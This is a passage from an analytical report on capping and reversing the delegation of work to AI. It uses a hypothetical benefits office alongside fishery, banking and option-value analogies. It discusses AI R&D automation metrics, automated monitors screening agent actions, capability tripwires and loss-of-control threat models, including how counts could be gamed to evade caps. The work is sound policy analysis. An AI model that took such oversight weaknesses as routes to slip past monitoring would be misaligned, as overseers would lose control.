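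Even this rough version shows that a round-number limit may be less cautious than it sounds. A requirement that people decide at least a fifth of claims would leave 20 caseworkers to retrain colleagues for 80 posts. Each would have to retrain four in six weeks, assuming that all 20 are qualified and nothing goes wrong. With the safety factor, each would need the capacity to retrain eight. If everyone who still decides claims is qualified, the largest share that the office can delegate is rF/(1 + rF). This is one third at the values above, and would be one half if each caseworker could retrain two colleagues.

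An office that wants to automate more can therefore raise its cap by making retraining faster, for instance with up-to-date manuals and regular practice for supervisors. Better testing would help less. If the ministry tested all 70 caseworkers and again found 83% qualified, the cap would rise only from 27 posts to 29. By the tenth year, new staff need 78 weeks of training, so nobody could be ready in six weeks, and both r and the cap would be zero.

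Several assumptions behind PBR do not hold for caseworkers. The ½ comes from logistic growth, in which animals multiply fastest per head when there are few of them. When only a few caseworkers are left, they are busy with claims and each probably trains fewer people, so the ½ does not apply. Training also needs funding, which whale reproduction does not, and the office may have bought the AI system to stop spending money on training.

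PBR limits deaths per year because a stock replaces some of its losses every year. A yearly limit on new delegation would be much weaker, since an office could hand over another 5% of its claims each year and have handed over everything in 20 years without breaking the limit. The office formula instead limits the total delegated. Each post that goes to the AI system also leaves one fewer caseworker keeping in practice, which lowers the cap by half a post with the values above.

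The ministry must also decide whether its offices share one allowance. Regulators set PBR separately for each stock, because a total that is safe for a whole ocean could still wipe out the dolphins in one bay. Offices that can lend each other trained staff within six weeks could reasonably share an allowance. But if ten offices each plan to call back the same 20 retired caseworkers, they are 180 people short in total, even though each plan looks sound on its own.

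### Measuring how much people have delegated

Delegation across a company or an economy is harder to count than claims. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would look at AI's part in drafting laws and running agencies, and at whether legislation is getting too complex for people to follow. These indicators follow from the argument about institutions that need people less. They would be hard to cap because national accounts do not separate AI from other capital, and companies do not record which of their decisions an AI system effectively made.

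The most detailed work so far covers a single industry, AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. They recommend using the metrics together because each has a weakness.

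Headcount is an obvious but poor measure of how much work has been delegated to AI. Until automation is complete, people may become more valuable because they do the work AI cannot. A company might keep hiring while AI takes over most of its work. A cap based on headcount would then reveal no problem until late, much like the rising wages in the model that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Companies could survey researchers about what part AI played in major decisions, such as launching a training run, but researchers may understate it to protect their reputations. Companies could also track defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it. That would measure the oversight gap most directly, though much of the work mixes human and AI contributions, and existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Time-tracking software could record when researchers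 move from writing code to reviewing it, but it can't measure how hard they are thinking.

Chan and colleagues also suggest permission lists, which record the actions an AI system may take and how much human approval each requires. These lists measure delegated authority rather than delegated work, and a company could enforce a limit on that authority in software. But at the benefits office, a permission list would have been reassuring even in the eighth year, because the system had no permission to refuse a claim.

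Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to measure the work itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, took the idea from O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its researchers listed more than 60 tasks in AI research, from watching over a training run to repairing a computing cluster, and rated each on how far current AI automates it. The levels, which others have since labeled AL0 to AL5, are these:

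| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the task and review everything |
| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
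| AL5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI may do research in ways that make some human tasks unnecessary, such as writing memos to share findings. A list of human tasks could then miss much of what AI is doing.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied these levels to its own work. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure became a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

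In August, the company's model Claude worked at AL4 ("leads") for 26% of the research and development measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts that share at under 1% in February, and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July researchers sampled 20% of activities each week, and that an agent built on Claude classified 15,000 tasks using internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

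For a cap, that risk matters much more than sample size. If every task counts equally, chance alone would move a 26% share of 15,000 tasks by less than a percentage point. But AL3 and AL4 differ only in how closely people direct the work, which is hard to judge from a Slack thread. Suppose the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4. The true share would then be about 19%, and a company with a 20% cap would wrongly appear to be well over it. A rater that erred in the other direction could hide a real breach. Having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers would give some idea of the error.

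An index of old tasks will also exaggerate how far people have withdrawn if AI takes over those tasks while people move on to new ones. Anthropic checked for this by comparing its tasks with a set from January 2026. TecnoAndroid reports that the comparison showed no increase in wholly new tasks done by people. This makes it less likely that the rise comes from the choice of tasks, at least over those months.

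The index also doesn't specify how closely people must supervise AI work. People supervise AL4 work by definition, but a research team that studies each result would get the same rating as one that glances at it. On Anthropic's main internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, automated systems did most of the checking. According to Mint, a monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

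Outsiders have struggled to check AI companies' internal figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about the company's models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things.

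METR later got much deeper access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster.

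That defense is reasonable for research details but less so for a single percentage. Fisheries regulators can count drowned porpoises without knowing where a fleet finds its fish. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to have them monitor metrics such as these. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the most sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Either arrangement could support a cap without making trade secrets public.

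### Proposals to cap the measures

No AI company or government has adopted a cap on the share of AI development that AI may lead. Anthropic publishes its index so that outsiders can follow the pace, but has not committed to keeping the number below any level. It expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

Some proposals come close to setting a limit. Chan and colleagues list minimum levels of human involvement in AI research among the things policymakers may need to decide on, but don't recommend a level. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to a summary in a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Someone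 would still have to decide how to measure that speed and what limit to set.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for measuring a different quantity, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He proposes using it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped that the field could agree to "common limits". Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because a company can compute it exactly on a fixed set of text, without needing a rater to decide who led a task.

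Perplexity measures a model's ability, not how much work people have handed to it. People may leave a capable model unused or let a weak one run a benefits office. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of ability. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it covers only the first stage of training, and that companies are hard to compare because their models split up text differently. OpenAI's figures show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable, so a cap on perplexity would barely have registered that progress.

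Anthropic's index is a better starting point for a delegation limit because it at least measures delegated work. The limit would still need a margin for rating errors. Readings would also need to be frequent, because AI-led work rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, and an annual audit could have missed the whole rise. The size of the limit and what a company must do when it exceeds it are separate decisions. For the size, the office example suggests asking how quickly people could take the work back, but nobody has published an estimate of that for AI research.

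### Ways around a cap

A cap on a number gives people a reason to change the number. Some will break the rule outright when the stakes are high enough, but people can do much to change the number without breaking the rule.

The ministry could largely stop the benefits office from leaving its caseworkers only the easiest claims by choosing by lottery which claims people must decide. Caseworkers would then see the full range of claims. The ministry would also get a fair comparison between human and AI decisions, which the office badly needed in the tenth year.

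If a cap limits the share of tasks that AI may lead, a company can lower that share by splitting the tasks people lead. Say AI leads 26 tasks out of 100. If managers divide half of the other 74 into two tickets each, AI now leads 26 out of 137, or 19%, although the work hasn't changed. Counting the hours that people would have needed for each task prevents this, but the company has to guess the hours for a task that no person has ever done.

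Relabeling is harder to stop. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely people direct the work, so a research team could break one general request into four smaller ones, approve each result with a click, and describe the whole as collaboration. A cap on AL4 alone would encourage this, especially at a company where most of the work is already just below AL4. A second cap on AL3 and AL4 combined would remove the incentive. At Anthropic, though, the two levels already account for more than 90% of the work, so a combined cap would either permit nearly everything or require people to take back much of the work from AI.

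Any rule for counting delegation must also distinguish helping a person from replacing them, and the same tool can do both. A caseworker who uses AI to find a regulation still decides the claim. One who reads only the AI's summary of a medical file has delegated the reading, and perhaps the decision too. If the ministry counts every use of AI, even searches will count toward the limit. But if it counts only decisions that no person signed, the office in its eighth year would appear to have delegated little except the easy approvals.

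The ministry could test for delegation by drawing a few claims at random each month, giving the caseworker the original file with the AI switched off, and seeing whether the caseworker can reach a decision and defend it. Work would then count as delegated if the people responsible for it could no longer do it, whatever the office calls the arrangement. The test would take some caseworker time and delay some claimants' decisions. Its results would also be noisier than a simple count, so the ministry would still need the count to enforce the cap from month to month, and would use the test to check whether the count still reflects how much work has been delegated.

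The more basic objection is that a cap prevents good delegation along with bad. If the AI system decides claims more accurately than people do, claimants whose cases are reserved for caseworkers are more likely to get a wrong decision. A cap could even weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work can free people to review results, and that AI agents leave records which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Researchers who have to write code by hand to stay under a cap have less time to check other code. But Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use the freed time to speed up development instead. And people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

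The objection is strongest for work that can stop for a while without hurting anyone. A benefits office that uses AI to write its newsletter needs no cap, because a late newsletter does no harm. Disability claims are different, since claimants can hold out for only six weeks. Even there, the ministry can cap delegation and still give claimants the benefit of the more accurate AI system by letting it offer a second opinion after the caseworker has recorded a decision. The office then pays for the work twice, so someone is likely to propose cutting the duplication first.

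## Thresholds that trigger a fixed response

In the worked example, the cap for the benefits office was 27 posts of work, and the office had already handed over 30. The formula doesn't specify what should happen next. The manager could freeze further automation, take three posts back, ask the ministry for more time or do nothing. A tripwire fixes in advance which response follows when the office exceeds the cap.

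The rule has five parts. The indicator is the amount of work delegated to the AI system, counted in posts. The threshold is the value that triggers the action, in this case 27 posts. The action might require the office to add no more automation and return the excess work to caseworkers within six months. A named body must take the action, and it should not be the office, which has its own reasons to wait. The rule should also state who may suspend it, on what grounds and for how long, because otherwise whoever is under the most pressure at the time will probably decide.

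Thresholds differ in how much discretion they leave to the body that must respond. Some trigger an automatic response, which the body must carry out. Others impose a duty to decide, so the body must consider the case by a set date and give reasons, but it may conclude that no action is needed. An intermediate kind triggers an action by default, unless someone with the authority to stop it records their reasons for doing so.

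A duty to decide overcomes inattention but does much less about reluctance, which is probably the bigger problem once an office depends on its AI system.

### Fish stocks

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate long distances or straddle national waters and the high seas. Under its Annex II, reprinted in Centre for International Law's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), managers should use two kinds of reference point, a limit at the edge of safe fishing and a target where they want the fishery to be. Reference points must "trigger pre-agreed conservation and management action", and managers also need measures to use as a stock approaches one. The risk of passing a limit must be very low. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reference Points & Rules* recommends a wider gap between target and limit when a species is vulnerable or the data are uncertain.

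A harvest control rule turns this into arithmetic. Take an invented stock with a limit of 20,000 tonnes and a threshold of 50,000. At or above the threshold, the fleet may catch 20% of the stock each year. At or below the limit it may catch nothing. In between, the rate falls in a straight line:

*harvest rate = 20% × (estimated stock − 20,000) / 30,000*

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Harvest rate | Allowed catch (tonnes) |
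|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20% | 16,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 13.3% | 5,300 |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 2,000 |
| 20,000 or less | 0% | 0 |

When the stock falls by 40%, from 50,000 tonnes to 30,000, the catch falls by 80%. Most of the cut to the fleet's catch comes while the stock is still above its limit and has a better chance of recovering.

The slope also makes the rule easier to accept. Suppose managers instead allowed a catch of 20% of the estimated stock all the way down to the limit, then closed the fishery. An estimate of 20,500 tonnes would permit a catch of 4,100 tonnes, and an estimate of 19,500 would permit none, so people would fight over the survey. Under the sloping rule, the same difference in estimates changes the permitted catch by about 70 tonnes.

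A sloped rule cannot correct a bad estimate of the stock. If the survey finds 50,000 tonnes when the true stock is 40,000, the fleet may take 10,000 tonnes. That is 25% of the actual stock, nearly double the rate the rule sets for a stock of that size. This is a reason to use a deliberately low estimate, as US regulators do for marine mammals.

Agreeing on thresholds is harder than calculating them. Annex II treats the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch as a minimum standard for a limit. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN talks, described this as a significant step forward. But according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, scientists at the Atlantic tuna commission noticed that their convention implied the same rate was the target, so fleets would have been aiming for a rate they were supposed to avoid.

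GFCM (2014), the fisheries commission for the Mediterranean, wanted advice to be based where possible on both the size of a stock and the pressure of fishing on it, ideally with a target, a threshold and a limit for each. Pressure can rise years before the stock visibly shrinks, so it gives an earlier warning. In the benefits office, the share of claims delegated corresponds to fishing pressure, and caseworkers' skill to the stock.

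### Banks, and a signal that comes late

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. *Bank Supervision* (April 1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this process had improved neither the bank's capital nor the underlying causes of its problems. GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

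In December 1991, Congress passed a version of this for banks. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section is meant to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term loss to the fund that insures deposits. Regulators sort banks into categories by several capital ratios. One divides capital by risk-weighted assets, and another, the leverage ratio, divides it by unweighted assets. Failing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category.

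| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Tougher orders, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
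| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

Closure is the default, but regulators can delay it if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, both agree and document why another action would better serve the law's purpose. Under the rule that LegalFix reprints, regulators may also treat a bank as one category lower because of problems other than capital, with some exceptions.

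The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first real test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. In that time 270 of them failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Of the other 299 banks, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were out of trouble.

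The banks that failed after going through the process cost the fund a median of 27.7% of their assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that failed without ever triggering it. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the benefit at 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These figures probably understate the rule's effect. A bank that raised capital early to stay out of the lower categories isn't among the 569, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. They also said the 90 days' notice brings higher bids for a failing bank. The rule also gave state regulators legal backing to close banks despite pressure to hold off.

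But the warning did come late. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalization. Of the 270 banks, 40% skipped the first of the three bottom categories and started in one of the two worst. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by inspectors general, also lists the inherent limitations of capital triggers and the sudden downturn among the factors that reduced the law's effectiveness.

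Regulators had usually noticed the trouble long before the banks failed. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days, so for these banks the delay in acting was a bigger problem than the delay in detecting the decline.

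GAO also tested indicators that might move sooner than capital. A rise of one standard deviation in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A model that combined several such measures, using data from early 2008, put the average one-year risk at about 20% for the banks that later failed without tripping the capital threshold, compared with 3% for healthy banks. If the model is right, four out of five banks with a 20% risk will still be open a year later, so that level of risk is a good reason to send in examiners but not to close the bank.

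Regulators later raised some of the ratios. The minimum for tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, was 4% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 and is now 6%, according to *Minimum capital requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. To be classed as well capitalized, a bank needs 8% under the current eCFR, up from 6%.

Silicon Valley Bank would have met a much higher capital threshold. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that at the end of 2022, ten weeks before the bank failed, its holding company had common equity of 12% of risk-weighted assets, more than the average for banks of its size.

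Silicon Valley Bank had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Because the bank had classified most of these bonds as ones it would hold to maturity, it could leave their losses out of its capital. Federal Reserve OIG (2023) puts the uncounted losses at $15.2 billion at the end of 2022, when the bank's equity was $15.5 billion. Subtracting the losses from equity, ignoring tax, leaves about 0.1% of the bank's $209 billion in assets, below the 2% line for "critically undercapitalized." Capital was a late signal partly because of how accountants defined it, and a ratio using market prices would have fallen below 2% during 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day on March 9, 2023.

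Since 2018, examiners had raised concerns about the bank's risk management and its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash on demand. The bank had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory program. Federal Reserve staff began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) conceded in its review that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

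Signature Bank, which failed two days later, is a clearer example of what a duty to decide can and can't do. The FDIC had made recommendations about the bank's liquidity in 2018 that were still open in 2023, and it took enforcement action only on the day before the bank failed. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating any serious concern that a bank had left uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Had that rule existed earlier, Signature's examiners would have had to consider escalating as early as 2019. GAO could not tell whether they would have acted. The FDIC then said it planned to require escalation in such cases.

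The 1991 law included standards for management, pay and asset quality, where problems tend to appear before capital falls. In 1994 Congress gave regulators considerable flexibility over how and when to enforce these standards, and between January 2018 and early 2024 the FDIC used them to escalate a concern only three times. US law thus requires a response to low capital, a late sign of trouble, but leaves the response to earlier signs optional.

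GAO wants Congress to add compulsory triggers based on factors such as interest rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials saw benefits in this, but warned that the factors behind the last crisis may not matter in the next one. This is a fair objection to a narrow trigger, and GAO partly answered it in its 2011 review by measuring how concentrated a bank's loans were in any one sector, not just commercial property, because the next crisis might start elsewhere.

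Federal Reserve officials defended discretion, arguing that specific criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new risks. A Bank for International Settlements report that GAO cites offers a sensible compromise, in which rules set a minimum and supervisors may go further. GAO recorded that Congress had not acted on the idea by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures.

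### A buffer built before any signal

After 2008 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, tried a tripwire that works in the other direction, called the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks would build up extra capital while lending boomed, and the authorities would release it in a crisis so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

The indicator is the credit gap. It equals private borrowing as a percentage of GDP minus the long-run trend of that percentage. The committee's guide links the gap to the buffer, which banks hold as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets:

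- With a gap of 2 points or less, the buffer is zero.
- With a gap between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- With a gap of 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

If borrowing is 170% of GDP and the trend is 164%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide gives 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

National authorities must make a decision that takes the guide into account, but they need not follow it. Many were slow to use the buffer. Raising it imposes a cost on banks at a time when loans are being repaid and nothing seems wrong. The gap is also a flawed signal, because a long boom raises the trend it is measured against. For years after the crash, Britain's gap was deeply negative and the formula would have kept the buffer at zero, even though households and firms still owed a great deal.

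The response was also delayed because banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase. In 2019, Germany announced a buffer of 0.25% to apply from July 2020, but the regulator cancelled the increase when the pandemic hit, before it took effect. The United States had kept its buffer at zero throughout.

From 2016, the Bank of England's policy was instead to hold the buffer at around 1% when risks were neither high nor low. It raised that neutral level to 2% in December 2019, but the actual rate was still 1% in March 2020, when the Bank cut it to zero. Nobody there had predicted a pandemic, and no measure of credit could have, but the Bank had a buffer to release because it had not waited for a signal to build one. The Basel Committee endorsed this "positive neutral" approach as an option in 2022, and several other countries have adopted it.

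A positive neutral rate does not rely on timing. It costs money every year, including years when nothing happens, but it covers shocks that no indicator would have detected. The benefits office could do the same by keeping a reserve of practiced caseworkers from its first year, whatever their test scores. This makes the most sense where the signal is poor and the reserve takes a long time to build, as is the case at the office.

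### Thresholds for AI models

In AI safety, "tripwire" has usually had a narrower meaning. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used the word for a capability that would require a developer to have certain protections in place. Under this kind of if-then commitment, if a model can do X, the company must delay developing or releasing it until protections Y are ready. At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds.

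Karnofsky wanted a tripwire to meet five conditions:

- A plausible account connects the capability to harm.
- The protections are hard enough to put in place that they need preparing in advance.
- Without them the damage could be very large, with a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
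- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Of the six candidate thresholds, two concerned chemical and biological weapons (one for amateurs and one for state programs) and two concerned cyberattacks. The other two concerned much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one example, an AI model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model passed, the developer should assume that it might be dangerous in the real world and act accordingly. Passing would not prove that it was dangerous, but no better test would be left.

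Karnofsky presented this as an early sketch, and it did not cover enforcement or accountability. Its criterion also excludes most slow harm, because a capability qualifies only if the damage would stay high after society had seen the danger and responded. Karnofsky excludes fraud, for example, because banks would respond to early cases by improving their defenses. That is reasonable for fraud, where victims complain, but the criterion depends on somebody noticing the harm, and the staff of the benefits office did not notice it.

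A year later, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreement on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level any of them becomes critical. No one had worked out how to set a threshold for several capabilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

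The companies' thresholds were hard to compare. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at the point where a model had been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. The first depends on what a model could do and the second on the effect its use has already had, so the same model could cross them years apart. Developers write these thresholds themselves and can revise them.

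Stix and colleagues suggest instead that whoever deploys a model control where it works, what tools it can access and what it has permission to do, and review these regularly. This comes closer to the problem of the benefits office, because it depends on how an institution uses AI. But they leave human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, and they reserve "loss of control" for events that do at least about $1.4 billion of economic damage, so a few thousand wrongly refused claims would not count. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost.

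Capability thresholds could all work perfectly and still miss slow dependence. The benefits office's model could stay exactly as capable for ten years, far below any of Karnofsky's six tripwires, while the staff forgot how to decide a claim. A more capable model might speed this up, but detecting it requires measuring how well the office can still decide claims without the model.

### A tripwire for dependence

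The number of refusals, whose doubling the court asked about in the tenth year, is a lagging indicator because it measures the harm itself and rises only once the harm has happened. Scores on blank claims change earlier but are noisy. The share of claims that people decide unaided changes earlier still and requires only counting. Perhaps the earliest sign is a fall in the number of new caseworkers learning to decide claims from a blank form, which began in the third year, when the office stopped replacing people who retired.

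Early indicators have a weaker link to the harm. An office might stop hiring because fewer people are applying for benefits, or it might have found another way to train newcomers. A tripwire on hiring would then raise a false alarm even though the count was accurate.

Nobody knows the right threshold for any of these. Fisheries managers often have the same problem, and when information is poor, Annex II requires them to set provisional reference points, for example by analogy with a similar, better-known stock. They must then monitor the fishery more closely so that they can correct those points. Karnofsky similarly argues that AI companies should not wait for consensus before committing to protections, since they are not waiting for it before building larger systems.

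The analogy is the weak point, because no benefits office has been studied well enough for another to rely on its numbers. A provisional threshold can also become permanent. When GAO reviewed the bank thresholds in 2011, they had not changed since 1992. Whoever sets a provisional threshold should also set a date for revising it.

Some of the uncertainty is ordinary noise, and for that part the ministry can at least calculate the consequences of each threshold it might choose. Suppose caseworkers' skill starts at 100 points and the ministry's yearly test has random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single score below the threshold triggers the alarm. In a steady office skill stays at 100, while in a declining one it falls by 2 points a year from the second year on.

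| Threshold | Steady office: chance of a false alarm within ten years | Declining office: year by which an alarm is more likely than not | Skill lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 67% | 3rd | 4 points |
| 90 | 6% | 6th | 10 points |
| 85 | 0.1% | 8th | 14 points |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 prevents the loss of 6 points of skill if the office is declining, but it raises the chance of a false alarm by about 61 percentage points if the office is steady. When the two cases are equally likely, 95 is the better choice if losing 6 points of skill would do more than about three fifths as much harm as a false alarm. GAO describes the same trade-off for banks, where a sensitive trigger puts healthy banks through expensive and unnecessary measures and an insensitive one lets unhealthy banks fail.

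How much a false alarm matters depends on the action it triggers, which the ministry chooses. If a score below 95 only requires inspectors to test four times as many caseworkers within two months, a 67% chance of doing that needlessly once in ten years is easy to accept. The second test, with its larger sample, would clear most steady offices. A score below 90 would require the office to stop adding automation, and a score below 85 would require it to give claims back to caseworkers. The harvest rule and the bank categories also impose mild steps early and severe ones late.

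Experience with banks suggests that even the mild steps should be compulsory. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were well aware of the problems, but no rule required them to act by a certain date. A compulsory retest is also hard to object to, because it requires few resources and doesn't by itself commit anyone to a decision.

The severe steps need to allow for exceptions. For example, if claims surge in the month when the office must return work to its caseworkers, enforcing the rule could leave people without money. The 90-day rule for failing banks is a fair model for such an exception. Two bodies, perhaps the ministry and an outside auditor, would have to agree to suspend the step, put their reasons in writing and set an end date for the suspension.

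## Keeping delegation reversible

The strictest of those steps requires the office to return claims to its caseworkers, but by the tenth year it cannot do this. Someone has to maintain the office's ability to return claims while nothing seems wrong, which costs money every year.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people tend to act too late to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems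 with leaded fuel. By the time people understood these problems, change was difficult.

Collingridge thought forecasting would never be good enough, so he advised choosing options that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover and fix, and should do little damage in the meantime. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

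For its user, an AI service has almost none of the features on Collingridge's list, so the purchase looks unusually easy to correct. The benefits office can start a subscription in a week, cancel it at a month's notice and build nothing. But a ministry that examines only the technology will miss that the office itself becomes harder to change as retired staff are not replaced and the manuals go out of date.

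Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy objects that this undermines the advice. If nobody can predict what a new technology will do, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for, since the mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy concludes that people can usually predict something, and that they should keep at least some correctable options among those they develop. That seems right for the office. A manager in the first year could have guessed that people who stop deciding claims get worse at it, even though nobody could have foreseen the trouble with back injuries.

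### What a way back is worth

Economists had already worked on the price of flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development of natural areas, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. If people leave a valley alone, they can still build on it next year, but if they build on it they can't get the valley back. Suppose they will know more by next year about what each choice is worth. Leaving the valley alone then has an extra value, on top of its ordinary benefits, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. In the simplest version, set out by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it is:

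*option value = E[max(keep, commit)] − max(E[keep], E[commit])*

Here "keep" and "commit" are the later benefits of each course, and E is the average over the possible futures. The first term is the average benefit to someone who waits for the news and then picks the better course, and the second is the average benefit to someone who picks now by comparing averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who has heard the news can still make the choice they would have made without it.

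In a hypothetical example, the ministry can automate claims in two ways. All amounts are in millions. The first is to close the manual process altogether, which gains 10 now. Later, there is a 70% chance that the system works well and gains another 20, and a 30% chance that it goes wrong and loses 40. The expected value is 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 12.

The ministry can instead keep the manual process ready, which reduces the immediate gain from 10 to 7. If the system works well, the later gain is still 20. If it goes wrong, the ministry returns to manual work and the later result is 0 instead of −40. The expected value is 7 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 21.

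In the formula, deciding after the news is worth 14 on average and deciding beforehand is worth 2, so the option is worth 12. It costs the ministry 3, leaving a net gain of 9.

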